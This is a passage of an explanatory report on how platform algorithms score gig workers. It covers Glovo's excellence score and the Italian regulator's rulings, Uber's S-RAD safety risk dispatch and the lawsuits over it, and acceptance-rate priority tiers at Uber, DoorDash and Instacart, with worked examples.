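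The score could also reinforce itself. Couriers with high scores had first pick of the busy slots, where they could make more deliveries, which raised their scores further. Couriers who booked late got quieter slots and fewer deliveries. They could still recover by working hard in those slots. The decision gives no figures on how often couriers moved up or down.

### How normalization changes the order

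Foodinho illustrated normalization with a fleet whose lowest value is 4 and whose highest is 5. It would stretch that range so that 4 became 0 and 5 remained 5. If the stretching is even, the formula is:

```
normalized value = 5 × (courier's value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)
```

A courier with a raw value of 4.2 would get 5 × 0.2 / 1 = 1.0. The raw value looks good, but the resulting score is close to the bottom because nearly everyone else in the city did slightly better.

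Normalizing a single component cannot change anyone's rank within it, so the courier with the second-best customer rating still has the second-best rating. But it can change the overall ranking, because it makes small differences in one component count for more against differences in another.

Two couriers in Florence with the same no-show and high-demand results can swap places when other couriers leave. If the first has a contribution of 3.0 and a raw customer rating of 4.2, and the second has a contribution of 2.6 and a raw rating of 4.4, these two components give them 2.74 and 2.62 points as long as ratings in the fleet run from 0 to 5. If the couriers with very poor ratings then leave and the lowest rating in the city rises to 4, the two couriers' ratings are rescaled to 1.0 and 2.0. The first courier now has 1.68 points and the second has 1.83.

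One very busy colleague can have a similar effect. Suppose the least active courier in a city has made no deliveries, the most active has made 200, and a third has made 100. The third courier's contribution is 2.5, but it falls to 2.0 if someone else then makes 250 deliveries.

There is a reasonable case for normalization, since the company has to rank couriers and the raw ratings barely distinguish them if almost all fall between 4 and 5. But couriers can't predict their scores from their own records. Foodinho told the Garante in a February 2024 risk assessment that it intended to eliminate normalization.

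### The 2021 decision and Jarvis

The Garante had examined the excellence score before. It inspected Foodinho in July 2019 and fined the company €2.6 million in its first decision, issued on June 10, 2021. According to the Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the company scored couriers to rank them for booking, and its automated processing excluded some of them from opportunities to work. Its privacy notice for couriers did not mention automated processing or profiling.

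The same decision covered Jarvis, the system that assigned orders to couriers. The Garante found that both Jarvis and the excellence score involved automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. It accepted that Foodinho could make such decisions because they were necessary for its contract with the couriers, but found that the company had violated the law by not giving couriers the required safeguards. These are at least the rights to have a person step in, to state their own view and to contest the decision. The Garante ordered Foodinho to add these safeguards, check regularly that the algorithms were fair and accurate, and prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback, but it did not forbid the company to rank couriers.

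The abstract doesn't explain how Jarvis chose a courier, but the 2024 decision lists the five inputs that Foodinho later reported using to assign orders. None of them measures past conduct. They are the courier's vehicle, the courier's position, the distance to the pickup point, the distance from there to the customer, and the battery level of the courier's phone.

That list came from the company and may not be complete. At an inspection in July 2023, Foodinho said that order assignment took account of "various elements". Its examples included other orders already assigned from the same store and the amount of cash the courier was carrying, neither of which was on that list. These don't measure conduct either, but Foodinho gave them only as examples, so there may be other inputs. One reason to believe the company is that making false statements to the Garante is a criminal offense in Italy.

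### Whether humans made the decisions

In the Garante's view, Foodinho changed little after 2021. Defending itself in the second case, the company said it made no fully automated decisions. It cited an expert report that counted how often staff had stepped in, for example by manually adding places to a slot, and called these interventions meaningful supervision. Even if the Garante disagreed, the company argued, the contract made the processing necessary.

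The Garante rejected these arguments in its decision of November 13, 2024. The expert had counted cases in which staff changed a score or a slot, but the question was who produced the scores. Staff also made few such changes, only 198 in seven days across Italy. Foodinho had 36,545 couriers who made at least one delivery in 2022. Not all of them worked in any given week, but 198 changes can't have amounted to a review of everyone's score. When staff added places to a slot, the places went to whoever was next in line, without anyone considering whether that courier's score was fair.

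The expert report had a similar weakness on deactivated accounts. It covered only deactivations linked to a human operator's email address. This search couldn't find accounts that the software closed by itself, so it was bound to suggest that people made the decisions. The report counted 3,768 deactivations between March 1 and December 20, 2022, while company data gave 6,369 for the whole year, almost 40 percent more per day. Staff would also have had to handle the 53,861 temporary blocks that the system imposed automatically, for instance when a courier's documents expired or they held too much cash.

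On the contract, the Garante replied that it had never disputed the company's right to make automated decisions. It objected, as in 2021, to the missing safeguards. Couriers who disagreed with their customer ratings could send a general complaint to the support team, but the app didn't show which customer or order a rating came from, so they could hardly argue that a particular one was unfair. The company gave no information on how it handled these complaints, which concerned only one of the four components.

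Article 22 also requires a significant effect, and Foodinho maintained that couriers were free to book whatever slots they liked. The Garante responded by citing the company's own table of how full each slot was. Many slots were 100 percent full, and in Rome and Milan this happened every day. A full slot doesn't prove that anyone missed out, since the last place might have gone to the last courier who wanted one. But Foodinho had justified the no-show component by saying that couriers who didn't turn up harmed others who could have booked the slot, which makes sense only if places were scarce. The evidence that the score affected access to work is therefore good, although the decision contains no estimate of the hours or money that couriers with low scores lost.

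A labor court in Turin reached the same conclusion about the score in March 2024. It called the system fully automated and found that booking priority significantly affected couriers' work.

Foodinho had explained the score to couriers in a video and on its website, but a privacy notice attached to their contracts stated that the company created no profiles and made no automated decisions. A later notice said that the score carried no risk of discrimination because its inputs did not reflect traits such as sex, age or disability, even indirectly. The Garante considered this plainly wrong, reasoning that customers' ratings can reflect prejudice and that counting deliveries can disadvantage people because of their age, sex or health. The Garante based this on the design of the score and did not compare results between groups, but a Palermo court had already found three of the score's four components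 discriminatory.

The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million this time. The case concerned the data of more than 35,000 couriers, according to Eurofound (2024), an EU agency that studies working conditions. The Garante also penalized the company for using facial recognition, collecting location data outside working hours and committing several other violations, so the sum doesn't show how serious it considered the score to be. It told Foodinho to let staff override the algorithm's results, to train them to do so, and to recheck its use of customer feedback whenever it changed the calculation.

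### What happened when couriers passed on an order

Foodinho told the Garante that it never deactivated an account because a courier had declined work. It also said that reassignment, its term for passing an order on to someone else, affected neither the courier's score nor their chances of getting other orders.

The company's own records contradicted the first statement. In the data Foodinho gave to its expert, operators had entered "REASSIGNMENTS" as the reason for disconnecting some couriers from the platform. The decision doesn't give the number of couriers or the threshold they had crossed, but the entries are strong evidence that the practice existed.

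Training slides for staff described a milder penalty. If a courier reassigned every order in a slot, Foodinho removed the slot's "guaranteed" status. Each city could adjust this rule. The Garante took this to mean that the courier lost the booking and the orders that would have come with it. The company replied that the measure protected the service and did not reduce anyone's opportunities to work.

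Foodinho's statement about the score was correct in a narrow sense, because reassignment was not one of the four components. However, Foodinho warned couriers on its website that the algorithm might need time to find them a new order after a reassignment, and that this could slow the growth of their excellence score. A refusal could therefore lower the score by reducing the number of deliveries. The Garante held that the company had broken an Italian law that forbids platforms from excluding couriers, or giving them less work, for not accepting a job.

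### The second rating

In July 2023, after receiving a report about the courier app, inspectors looked at the data passing between the app and Glovo's servers. They found a value called "rating" next to the excellence score. Foodinho's representatives said they did not know what the value meant. The inspection record then contains a statement that it was a variable in the excellence score.

In the database, the inspectors found a table of ratings based on customer feedback, including ratings for couriers in Italy. Foodinho now explained that these ratings were different from the number in the app. The database ratings ran from 0 to 1 and belonged to "flex", a way of working without booked slots that Glovo used in other countries. The system still calculated them for Italian couriers, but the company said that nobody used them in Italy. It said the number in the app was left over from an older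 version, obsolete since 2021, and that the server returned 4.5 for every courier. The inspectors queried the server themselves and received 4.5.

This was probably the rating that AlgorithmWatch reported didn't match any of Glovo's published scores. If so, the suspicion that Glovo used it to rank couriers was mistaken, at least from 2021 onward, because every courier had the same rating.

The value between 0 and 1 is harder to dismiss. It varied from courier to courier and reflected what customers thought of them, so Foodinho could have used it. The Garante accepted that it had not, but the decision cites no test of this beyond the company's explanation. There is some reason to doubt that explanation. Foodinho had also assured the Garante that "Bad rating", an option in the system, was not used in Italy as a ground for blocking or deactivating accounts. According to the Garante, operators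 had disconnected couriers for that reason. The company's statements about what it didn't use were therefore not always reliable, though this doesn't show that operators relied on the value between 0 and 1, since customer feedback also fed into the excellence score.

The Garante considered the existence of the ratings a violation in itself. It found that Foodinho was processing data it didn't need, and that the fixed 4.5 rating was inaccurate because it didn't describe any actual person. The company removed the fixed value on January 10, 2024. Given how complex the technology was, the Garante treated the company's ignorance of the rating as a sign of serious negligence.

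### What researchers could learn from the app

Separately from the inspectors, the group Reversing.Works had reverse-engineered the courier app. According to EDRi, the researchers posed as a courier, ran the app on a special version of Android that let them observe activity hidden from ordinary users, and analyzed the app's network traffic. They found that the app tracked couriers' movements outside working hours while running in the background, and that it sent information about their location and activities to companies that Glovo had not disclosed.

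The 2023 report *Exercising workers rights in algorithmic management systems*, by Agosti, Bronowicka and colleagues, presents the work. Its publisher, the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), recommends that workers who want to examine such systems do the same, combining reverse engineering with help from unions and data protection authorities.

The inspections largely confirmed the findings about location. The Garante established that couriers' location data went to Google Maps and to Braze, a company that sends messages to app users, even when couriers were off shift. Until August 22, 2023, this could happen when the app was not open. Foodinho blamed technical errors for some of the transfers and said it had stopped them as soon as it learned of them.

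This kind of analysis is strong evidence of what the app sends and receives, because the researchers can record the data directly and others can repeat the test. It can't reveal what happens on the company's servers. The researchers could have compared many couriers' accounts and noticed that the 4.5 rating never changed, which would have suggested it was a placeholder. They could not have found the Florence weights this way unless the server had sent them to the phone.

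The score shown to have affected Glovo couriers' work was the excellence score, which they knew about but didn't have enough information to check. Glovo also had an undisclosed rating, which the Garante found unlawful. Some later accounts claim more than this. For example, The Progressive Post, a political magazine, writes that Reversing.Works had uncovered "hidden performance scores" at Glovo.

### Appeals and missing records

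Foodinho challenged the 2021 decision, and a court in Milan annulled it in April 2022. In September 2023 Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, overturned that judgment and left the company free to resume the case before a lower court. Foodinho let the case lapse, so the 2021 decision became final without a court having reviewed and approved each of its findings.

The 2024 decision gave Foodinho 30 days to either go to court or settle by paying half the fine. It is unclear whether the company did either. Unions have also pursued cases about Glovo's algorithm. NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a union handbook for couriers, lists a Palermo judgment of December 2025 that confirmed an earlier ruling against the company over transparency.

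Four couriers are suing Foodinho in Milan for employment rights and back pay for 2019 to 2025, and the judge asked the company for documents on their shifts and on its "incentive system". LaPresse (2026) reports that at a hearing in January 2026, Glovo's general manager for Italy said the company had deleted the historical shift data from May 19, 2025, on the instructions of its privacy officer. The company argued that the data no longer existed because it had abolished the incentive system. LaPresse doesn't specify whether that system was the excellence score. When the judge asked about penalties for couriers, the manager said that "nothing happens", as far as he knew.

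The deletion could have a legitimate explanation. In 2024 the Garante criticized Foodinho's plan to keep booking records and excellence scores for ten years after a courier's contract ended, and ordered it to set storage periods that matched its actual needs. But the couriers' lawyers called the company's account implausible and pointed out that Foodinho had produced such data in a similar case. If the records are gone, the couriers can no longer use them to show which slots they tried to book, what their scores were at the time, and how much work they lost as a result.

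## Safety risk scores in ride-hailing dispatch

The scores at Deliveroo and Glovo affected who could book hours, while Uber uses a risk score after a rider has asked for a car. Its system, Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD), scores each possible pairing of driver and rider from 0 to 1 based on the risk of sexual assault or misconduct, and favors pairings with lower scores. Most of what outsiders know about S-RAD comes from lawsuits by passengers who say drivers assaulted them.

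### How S-RAD rates a pairing

*Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on sealed court records, traces Uber's risk-scoring system, S-RAD, to 2016, when the company's data scientists reported that safety incidents were rare but predictable. A 2017 presentation described a model with 43 predictors, including the number of bars near the pickup point. Uber tested S-RAD in Los Angeles in 2018 and had extended it across the United States by 2022. Dispatch also considers distance and how many drivers and riders are nearby, so a high risk score probably reduces a pairing's matching weight. Uber hasn't published how much extra waiting it accepts for a lower score.

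More details came out at a federal trial in Phoenix that ended in February 2026. According to Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent*, the score's inputs include the location, the time of day and the driver's rate of weekend and nighttime requests. A higher rate raises the score, on the theory that these drivers may be looking for vulnerable passengers. Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science, testified that the score doesn't consider the driver's gender or past complaints against the driver.

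The testimony about complaints is surprising because, if Wong's description is right, S-RAD does not use one of the best warning signs Uber had found. The 2017 model used drivers' safety incident history and feedback from riders who reported a "creepy driver". According to internal documents cited by Steel, offenders, whether drivers or passengers, usually had low ratings and earlier complaints of sexual misconduct. Uber may have removed complaints from the model before the 2023 trip in the Phoenix case. It also handles complaints separately, by banning drivers who receive several safety reports.

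Uber's own explanation of night work also seems to conflict with the account given at trial. In *Uber’s record on safety is clear*, Nilles (2025), the company's head of safety for the Americas, writes that a new rider who requests a late trip from a nightlife area may get a more experienced driver "with a strong record of late-night trips" and good feedback. In that example, night work helps the driver. The two accounts are compatible if S-RAD measures, for example, both the number of late trips a driver has completed and the share of the driver's requests that come at night. A driver with 3,000 trips, a third of them late, would then look better than one with 60 trips, nearly all of them late. Neither source defines the measures precisely enough to confirm this.

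Uber also sets thresholds above which it can block a trip, and these vary by city and time of day. Steel quotes an internal document from 2024 saying that the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk". This can happen without any malfunction, because even the lowest-scoring pairing available outside a bar at closing time may be high-risk.

### Scoring pairings or scoring drivers

Nilles says S-RAD doesn't flag "high risk" drivers and is only meant to improve pairings. This is partly right, since the same driver can have a low score for an airport trip at noon and a high one for a trip from a nightclub. But when Uber chooses among several drivers for one request, the pickup point, the hour and the rider are the same for all of them, so only facts about the drivers can make the pairings' scores differ.

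Suppose, to simplify, that the score is the sum of a trip part and a driver part. A late request from outside a bar has a trip part of 0.50. Driver A, who seldom works at night, adds 0.10, and driver B, who mostly works at night, adds 0.25, so their scores are 0.60 and 0.75. Most of each score comes from the trip, but the difference comes entirely from the drivers. B would therefore get a higher risk score than A for every other request too.

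Uber's model is probably more complicated. For example, a driver's rate of night work might count only for late trips, so that B loses priority only at night. That would fit Uber's description better. Even so, S-RAD is partly a behavioral score, because at least one input is a record of when the driver has worked.

### The Phoenix verdict and later cases

Jaylynn Dean sued Uber, saying her driver raped her during a trip in November 2023. S-RAD had scored the pairing 0.81, higher than the late-night average for the Phoenix area. Uber didn't tell her, and Wong testified that giving riders this information wouldn't be practical. The driver had passed several background checks and had five-star ratings, according to ABA Journal's *$8.5M jury verdict awarded in Uber driver sexual assault trial*. Courthouse News doesn't give the average or the spread of scores, so it's unclear whether 0.81 was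 unusually high for that hour.

Several plaintiffs, including Dean, argued that the app was a defective product because it didn't block pairings with too many risk factors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed that argument before the trial, in *Pretrial Order No. 28* (2025). It compared the algorithm to a dispatcher who sends drivers to riders. Dispatching is a service, and product liability law doesn't cover services. Whether Uber used the right inputs was a question about how carefully it provided the service, so the plaintiffs could still criticize S-RAD, but only as part of a negligence claim.

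On February 5, 2026, the jury awarded Dean $8.5 million. It found that the driver was an "apparent agent" of Uber, meaning Dean could reasonably believe he was acting on the company's behalf. *Uber's Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims* (Brown, 2026) reports that jurors rejected the claims of negligence and defective design and awarded no punitive damages. Dean's lawyers had asked for $140 million in total.

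The verdict is weak evidence about S-RAD in either direction, and the testimony and internal documents are more informative about dispatch. Apparent agency depends on how Uber presented its drivers to the public, so the jury could find for Dean without deciding that the score was flawed or that Uber should have blocked the trip. The jury rejected the negligence claim, which concerned Uber's safety measures in general. That meant only that Dean hadn't proved the claim, although Uber said the verdict affirmed that it had "acted responsibly".

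Other trials have had mixed results. In September 2025, a state jury in San Francisco found Uber negligent but decided that its negligence wasn't a substantial factor in the assault. In April 2026, a federal jury held Uber liable in a North Carolina case and awarded $5,000. The judge had already ruled that Uber was a common carrier in that state, meaning a transport company that has a duty to carry passengers safely and can't pass that duty on to drivers. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that the judge's reasons included Uber's control over ride matching. That control is hard to reconcile with Uber's argument that it merely connects riders with independent drivers, since steering riders toward safer pairings goes beyond connecting them.

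Uber said it would appeal both federal verdicts. In March, it asked the judge to overturn the Phoenix award, arguing that Arizona law doesn't allow this kind of liability (Kang, *Uber Says $8.5M Bellwether Sex Assault Verdict Can't Stand*, 2026). It is unclear whether the judge has ruled. The plaintiffs' lawyers said in a statement that Uber settled another federal case in October 2026, less than 48 hours after jury selection (PR Newswire, *Uber Settles Background Check Sexual Assault Case*, 2026). Nearly 3,400 federal cases were pending in April.

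### What a high score means

Wong testified that Uber uses the score to compare pairings in real time and that reading it as a probability would be misleading. A score of 0.81 doesn't mean an 81 percent chance of assault. Nilles puts the rate of the most serious reports at 1 in 5 million trips, which is too low for any realistic score to identify trips on which an assault was likely.

However, a score can be useless for predicting a single trip and still be good at ranking trips. During Wong's deposition, a lawyer for Dean suggested that Uber could prevent half of all reported sexual assaults by blocking the tenth of trips with the highest scores. This was a lawyer's suggestion, and Courthouse News doesn't describe the analysis behind it. If it's right, and if the same proportions hold for the most serious reports, the risks are:

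```
top tenth of trips:   0.5 / 0.1 = 5    × average  =  1 in 1 million
all other trips:      0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 × average  =  1 in 9 million
```

A trip in the top tenth would be nine times as risky as a trip outside it, but only one in a million trips in the top tenth would result in one of these reports.

Uber counted 6.3 billion trips in the United States from 2017 to 2022. At a rate of 1 in 5 million trips, about 1,260 would have led to the most serious reports. Blocking the tenth of trips with the highest risk scores would have meant refusing 630 million trips to prevent the incidents behind about 630 of those reports, assuming the riders got home safely some other way. Nilles argues that many wouldn't have, because refusing late-night requests from bars would strand people and encourage them to drive drunk or walk. That is a good argument against refusing riders altogether, but a weaker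 one against blocking one pairing when another driver is a few minutes away.

The result depends heavily on which reports one counts. Over the same six years, Uber received about 400,000 reports of sexual assault or misconduct of any kind, or 1 for every 16,000 trips. If half of these also came from a tenth of trips, the risk in that tenth would be about 1 in 3,100. Nilles told Steel that about three quarters of the reports concerned less serious behavior, such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance, and that Uber hadn't audited them. But Uber employees acknowledged that victims probably underreport. If only one in ten of the most serious incidents reached the company, the risk in the top tenth would be 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in a million.

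These figures can justify steering, because sending a different driver makes the rider wait briefly and takes one trip from the first driver. A small reduction in risk may be worth that when Uber repeats the choice millions of times. The figures don't justify suspecting an individual driver. A driver who made 2,000 trips a year, all in the top tenth, would work for 500 years on average before receiving one of the most serious reports. Some drivers are far more dangerous than that average, but a score based on place, time and working hours doesn't distinguish them from colleagues who work the same shifts.

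Steering also can't remove all the risk that blocking could. If a trip is risky because it starts outside a bar at 2 am, changing the driver leaves that part of the risk in place. This may help explain why Uber claims a much smaller benefit than the plaintiffs' 50 percent. Nilles says S-RAD has reduced the rate of sexual assault and misconduct reports by 10 percent since its launch.

Uber hasn't explained how it arrived at the 10 percent. Nilles calls it part of an overall drop of 44 percent between 2017 and 2022, but the 44 percent covers only serious sexual assault, while the 10 percent seems to include lesser misconduct. A controlled test could plausibly have measured the effect on reports overall. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent fall, Uber would need about 24 million trips without S-RAD, which would produce roughly 1,500 reports, and the same number of trips with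 it. For the most serious reports, each group would need about 7.5 billion trips, more than Uber's US total for the six years. So the 10 percent may be accurate for reports overall, but probably no one has measured the effect on the most serious ones.

An earlier result is harder to interpret because Steel doesn't give the share of trips that the system labeled high-risk. Steel quotes a 2018 report saying that, in the Los Angeles test, the system "correctly anticipated 15 percent of sexual assaults" on Uber's basic service. Those trips would be 15 times as risky as the average if the system had labeled 1 percent of trips, but if it had labeled 15 percent, it would have done no better than choosing at random.

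### What night work may cost a driver

Some drivers work at night because they have a day job or look after children until a partner comes home. If a high rate of night requests raises a driver's S-RAD score, these drivers may lose priority for some trips because of when they are free to work, even if no one has complained about them. They may never learn that their schedule affected their score.

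Drivers could lose little work. S-RAD can pass over a driver only when a suitable alternative is nearby, and that driver may get another request within minutes. The loss would be larger on slow nights, when several drivers are waiting and few people want a ride. Losing priority for late-night requests from bars would also affect night drivers more than day drivers, because those trips are likely to make up much of a night driver's work.

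If Nilles's example is typical, newcomers may be worse off than regular night drivers. A driver needs late trips to build a strong late-night record, but Uber may give those trips to people who already have one. Glovo's excellence score could reinforce itself in the same way.

Neither Uber nor the trial coverage gives figures for S-RAD's effect on drivers' earnings. Uber could estimate this from its dispatch logs by finding requests where S-RAD changed which driver was chosen, then comparing the two drivers' waiting times and earnings over the next few hours. Counting only the lost trip would exaggerate the harm, because the driver who lost it might have earned nearly as much on the next one.

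### Women-preference matching

S-RAD leaves out the driver's gender, according to Wong, although Uber's internal documents say that most offenders are men and most victims are women. But the rate of night work may be correlated with gender. According to one internal document that Steel cites, safety concerns keep some women from driving at certain hours. If those hours are mostly at night, men will have higher rates of night work on average, and a score that penalizes night work will lower their priority slightly more often. Nobody has published data on whether this happens.

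Women-preference matching uses gender openly. Uber first introduced it in Saudi Arabia in 2019, where women drivers could choose to carry women passengers. According to Steel, the company found that pairing women drivers with women passengers made rides much safer for both, but it delayed offering the option in the United States. Internal messages mention culture wars, political backlash and the risk of lawsuits, including gender discrimination claims, which Uber estimated could cost more than $100 million. Uber planned a pilot for November 2024 but postponed it days after Donald Trump's election. In July 2025, it announced tests in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Detroit.

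In the July 2025 order, the judge who dismissed the claims about blocking risky pairings allowed plaintiffs to argue that Uber's lack of an option to match by gender was a product defect. He reasoned that such an option would be a feature riders control, like parental controls on social media, and would only filter the algorithm's results. According to the Daily Journal, Dean's lawyers pointed out at the Phoenix trial that Lyft already let women request women drivers. The jury rejected the design claim.

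Male drivers have since sued over women-preference matching, as Uber had feared. It is unclear whether any court has ruled on their claims. The option treats men differently, since a woman who uses it asks for a driver who isn't a man. It is less clear how much work they lose. A woman driver who is already busy can accept these requests only by giving up others, and many of those will go to men. Men would lose more if women drivers had been idle, or if the option drew more women into driving.

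Male drivers at least know that the option exists and can challenge it in court. A driver who loses a late-night trip because of S-RAD sees only that no offer came and would need Uber's dispatch records to find out why.

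## Acceptance rates, priority tiers and how workers adapt

Uber's drivers can't see their S-RAD scores, but they can look up their acceptance rate in the app. Uber, DoorDash and the grocery delivery company Instacart use visible figures like this to sort workers into priority tiers, status levels that bring earlier, more or better offers. The companies publish many of the rules for reaching a tier but say much less about how much work people lose by missing one.

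### From better information to better offers

Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* describes an early Uber incentive that guaranteed hourly rates to drivers who went to particular places at peak times and met conditions such as a high acceptance rate.

By 2019, a high acceptance rate could also give drivers more information about trips. Uber (2019) told drivers in Australia and New Zealand that members of the upper tiers of Uber Pro, its loyalty program, could see a trip's duration and direction before accepting it if they accepted at least 85 percent of requests. The company said their rate did not otherwise affect the trips they received. Drivers therefore had to accept most trips without these details before they could use them to choose between trips, and could then refuse no more than 15 percent of requests if they wanted to keep seeing them.

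Uber's *Advantage Mode and Driving Insights* (2024) announced a pilot in nine US markets. To qualify, drivers had to accept at least 25 percent of requests, cancel no more than 8 percent, have at least 4.85 stars and score at least 75 for safe driving, which an outside company measured with the phone's sensors. Drivers who qualified earned 5 percent more on most non-premium rides and received more exclusive requests, which Uber sends to one driver at a time. Other drivers got more of their work through Trip Radar, a list of requests that several drivers can see and ask for.

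In February 2026, Uber merged the pilot into a new version of Uber Pro with four tiers: Blue, Gold, Platinum and Diamond (Uber, 2026). Under the terms, which Uber last changed in August, drivers in Gold and above get a larger share of exclusive requests, priority when two or more drivers ask for the same Trip Radar trip and, in most places, the extra 5 percent (Uber, 2026). Diamond drivers also go to the front of the queue at airports. According to Uber's undated page *What if you had even more trip options to choose from?*, closeness to the pickup is the most important factor in Trip Radar matching. The 2026 terms don't specify how much farther away a Gold driver can be and still get a trip ahead of a Blue one.

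The acceptance rate that each tier requires now varies by city, and drivers have to look it up in the app. The older version of Uber Pro, which still applies in New York City, Colorado, Washington and Oregon, requires 75 percent to keep a tier, or 60 percent in Denver. The 2024 pilot required a far lower rate than the 2019 program, but pay and offers now depend on whether drivers meet the requirement. The choosiest tenth of drivers in the simulation based on Lyft's data would fall well short of even 25 percent.

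For its food couriers, Uber (2025) published these requirements in May 2025:

| Tier | Acceptance rate | Cancellation rate | Satisfaction rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | none | none | none | none |
| Gold | at least 30% | at most 8% | at least 90% | 25 |
| Platinum | at least 50% | at most 5% | at least 92% | 50 |
| Diamond | at least 50% | at most 5% | at least 92% | varies by city |

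In some markets, couriers need an acceptance rate of 50 percent for Gold and 70 percent for the tiers above it. Couriers in Gold and above get priority for higher-paying restaurant deliveries. A delivery earns six points at dinnertime, three at lunchtime and one at other times, so a courier can earn enough points for Gold with five dinner deliveries but would need 25 deliveries in the middle of the afternoon. Like the high-demand component at Glovo, the points favor people who can work in the evening.

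DoorDash's *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible* (2024) describes a single score out of 100, with up to 35 points for completing accepted orders, 30 for being on time, 25 for the acceptance rate and 10 for customer ratings. Couriers needed 60 points for Silver, 65 for Gold and 75 for Platinum. The current version, described on DoorDash's help page *Overall Dasher Rating*, adds a quality rate and the number of orders in the last 30 days. Platinum couriers get priority on all offers, followed by Gold, Silver and then everyone else. The help page doesn't give the new weights, but couriers can see their points for each factor in the app.

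Tiers can also determine who books hours first, as the scores did at Deliveroo and Glovo. According to DoorDash's *New York City Dasher Rewards Program*, Platinum couriers can schedule work up to six days ahead, Gold couriers three days and Silver couriers two.

Instacart's Cart Star Rewards program requires its workers, called shoppers, to complete 20 orders per quarter for Gold, 100 for Platinum and 300 for Diamond, along with a customer rating of 4.7 and a minimum quality score. Instacart doesn't list an acceptance rate among the requirements. Near a store, Diamond shoppers see available jobs first, followed by Platinum, Gold and those without a tier.

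### What it costs to decline

All three companies say workers are free to decline jobs. DoorDash has no minimum acceptance rate, according to its *Dasher Ratings Explained*. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a presentation on a Minnesota government website, lists acceptance and cancellation rates among the things that don't lead to deactivation. Instacart tells shoppers they are "never penalized for not accepting" a batch, its term for a job of up to four orders.

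These statements are accurate if a penalty means losing the account. But DoorDash also tells couriers that those who accept more offers are more likely to reach the higher tiers. Unlike a fuel discount, priority disadvantages other workers, because when a platform offers a well-paid order to Platinum couriers first, everyone else is less likely to get it.

How much one refusal lowers a worker's score depends on how the platform calculates it. DoorDash's 2024 announcement gives only the maximum points for each measure. If points rise in proportion to each rate, one more refusal in the last 100 offers lowers the score by a quarter of a point. On that assumption, a courier who accepts 30 percent of offers, completes 98 percent of accepted orders, is on time for 90 percent and has nine points from customers would score 77.8 and reach Platinum.

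Some DoorDash areas use separate minimums instead of a combined score. Under the rules in DoorDash's *Dasher Rewards Program*, a courier whose acceptance rate falls below the minimum loses the tier, however good their other figures are. DoorDash presented the combined score as more flexible, which seems a fair description for couriers who decline many offers but deliver on time.

With a fixed threshold of 75 percent, a driver can refuse 25 of the last 100 requests without consequences but loses the tier on the 26th refusal. Regaining it can be slow because, as Uber's *Understanding acceptance and cancellation rates* explains, a new acceptance raises the rate only if it pushes an old refusal out of the last 100 requests. A driver who refused several trips one evening and has had 40 requests since must wait for about 60 more before those refusals start to drop out.

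At Instacart, declining orders affects a shopper's status indirectly. Diamond requires about 23 orders a week, and each order in a batch counts separately, so a poorly paid batch of four adds four times as much progress as a well-paid single order. A shopper who often declines large batches has to make up those orders some other way. Declining orders could indirectly lower a courier's excellence score at Glovo too.

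### How a low score can keep falling

When tiers affect the quality of offers, a small drop can lead to a larger one:

1. A worker's score falls below a threshold, and the worker loses priority.
2. People in higher tiers see the best jobs first and take many of them. The worker gets fewer offers, and more of them are poor.
3. The worker is as selective as before, and so declines a larger share.
4. The acceptance rate falls, and so does the number of completed jobs.
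5. The score falls again.

A worker in a lower tier can be left with a worse mix of jobs even if nobody sends them poor jobs on purpose. Suppose 100 jobs come in, half of them good, and workers in the higher tiers take 70 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the poor ones. That leaves 15 good jobs and 35 poor ones, so 30 percent of the remaining jobs are good, down from 50 percent.

Uber's rules can also slow recovery because only exclusive requests count toward a driver's acceptance rate, and Blue drivers get a smaller share of them. If a Gold driver gets 20 exclusive requests a day and a Blue driver gets 10, a refusal stays on the Gold driver's record for about five days and on the Blue driver's for about ten.

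Status can affect ratings too. Instacart shows customers a badge on the profiles of top shoppers. Instacart's *Our Commitment to Shoppers* reports that, in the company's own testing, customers who saw the badge were more likely to leave higher ratings and tips. A top shopper's good ratings may therefore result partly from the badge that earlier good ratings helped them earn.

The companies offer some protection. DoorDash gives new couriers perks for their first 50 deliveries, and Instacart gives new shoppers the highest priority for their first 10 batches. A DoorDash courier who makes 200 deliveries in a row while in Platinum can earn a pass that restores Platinum for a week after a drop to Gold or Silver. Instacart shoppers with 4,000 lifetime orders keep at least Platinum as long as their ratings hold up. These measures help new and well-established workers, but they do little for a courier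 with 500 deliveries and no pass who has a bad month.

### One week off

A hypothetical platform scores couriers out of 100. Half the score is the acceptance rate over the last 100 offers. The other half is the number of orders completed in the last four weeks, with full marks for 96 or more. Couriers with at least 80 points get priority.

```
score = 50 × acceptance rate + 50 × (orders in last four weeks / 96)
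```

Couriers A and B work the same hours and are equally selective. Each accepts 90 percent of good offers and 40 percent of poor ones. Their weekly results depend only on whether they have priority:

| | Good offers | Poor offers | Orders accepted and completed | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With priority | 24 | 6 | 24 | 80% |
| Without priority | 10 | 15 | 15 | 60% |

Workers A and B both start with priority and a score of 90. Then B takes a week off. B's acceptance rate stays at 80 percent, because B had no offers to decline, but B's four-week total falls from 96 orders to 72, which lowers the score to 77.5.

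The following week, A and B again work the same hours. A completes 24 orders and B only 15. B's acceptance rate slips to 75 percent and the four-week total to 63:

| | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the week off | 90 | 90 |
| After B's week off | 90 | 77.5 |
| After one more week of work | 90 | 70.3 |

If B carries on in the same way, the score falls to about 56, then rises to 61 and stays there. By then the calculation no longer includes the week off, but B still won't regain priority.

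B can rise above the line by accepting all 25 offers in the first week back. That raises the acceptance rate to 85 percent and the four-week total to 73, for a score of 80.5. To do this, B has to take nine poor jobs and one good one that B would normally refuse. A courier whose fuel costs more than those jobs pay may not be able to afford them, and so may stay below the line.

With a cutoff of 75 points, B would have kept priority and the week off would have had no lasting effect. DoorDash's 2024 pilot didn't include recent orders in the score, so a break would probably not have lowered it. The company now counts orders over the last 30 days, so a break can lower the score, but the help page doesn't list the weights that determine by how much.

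### How workers respond

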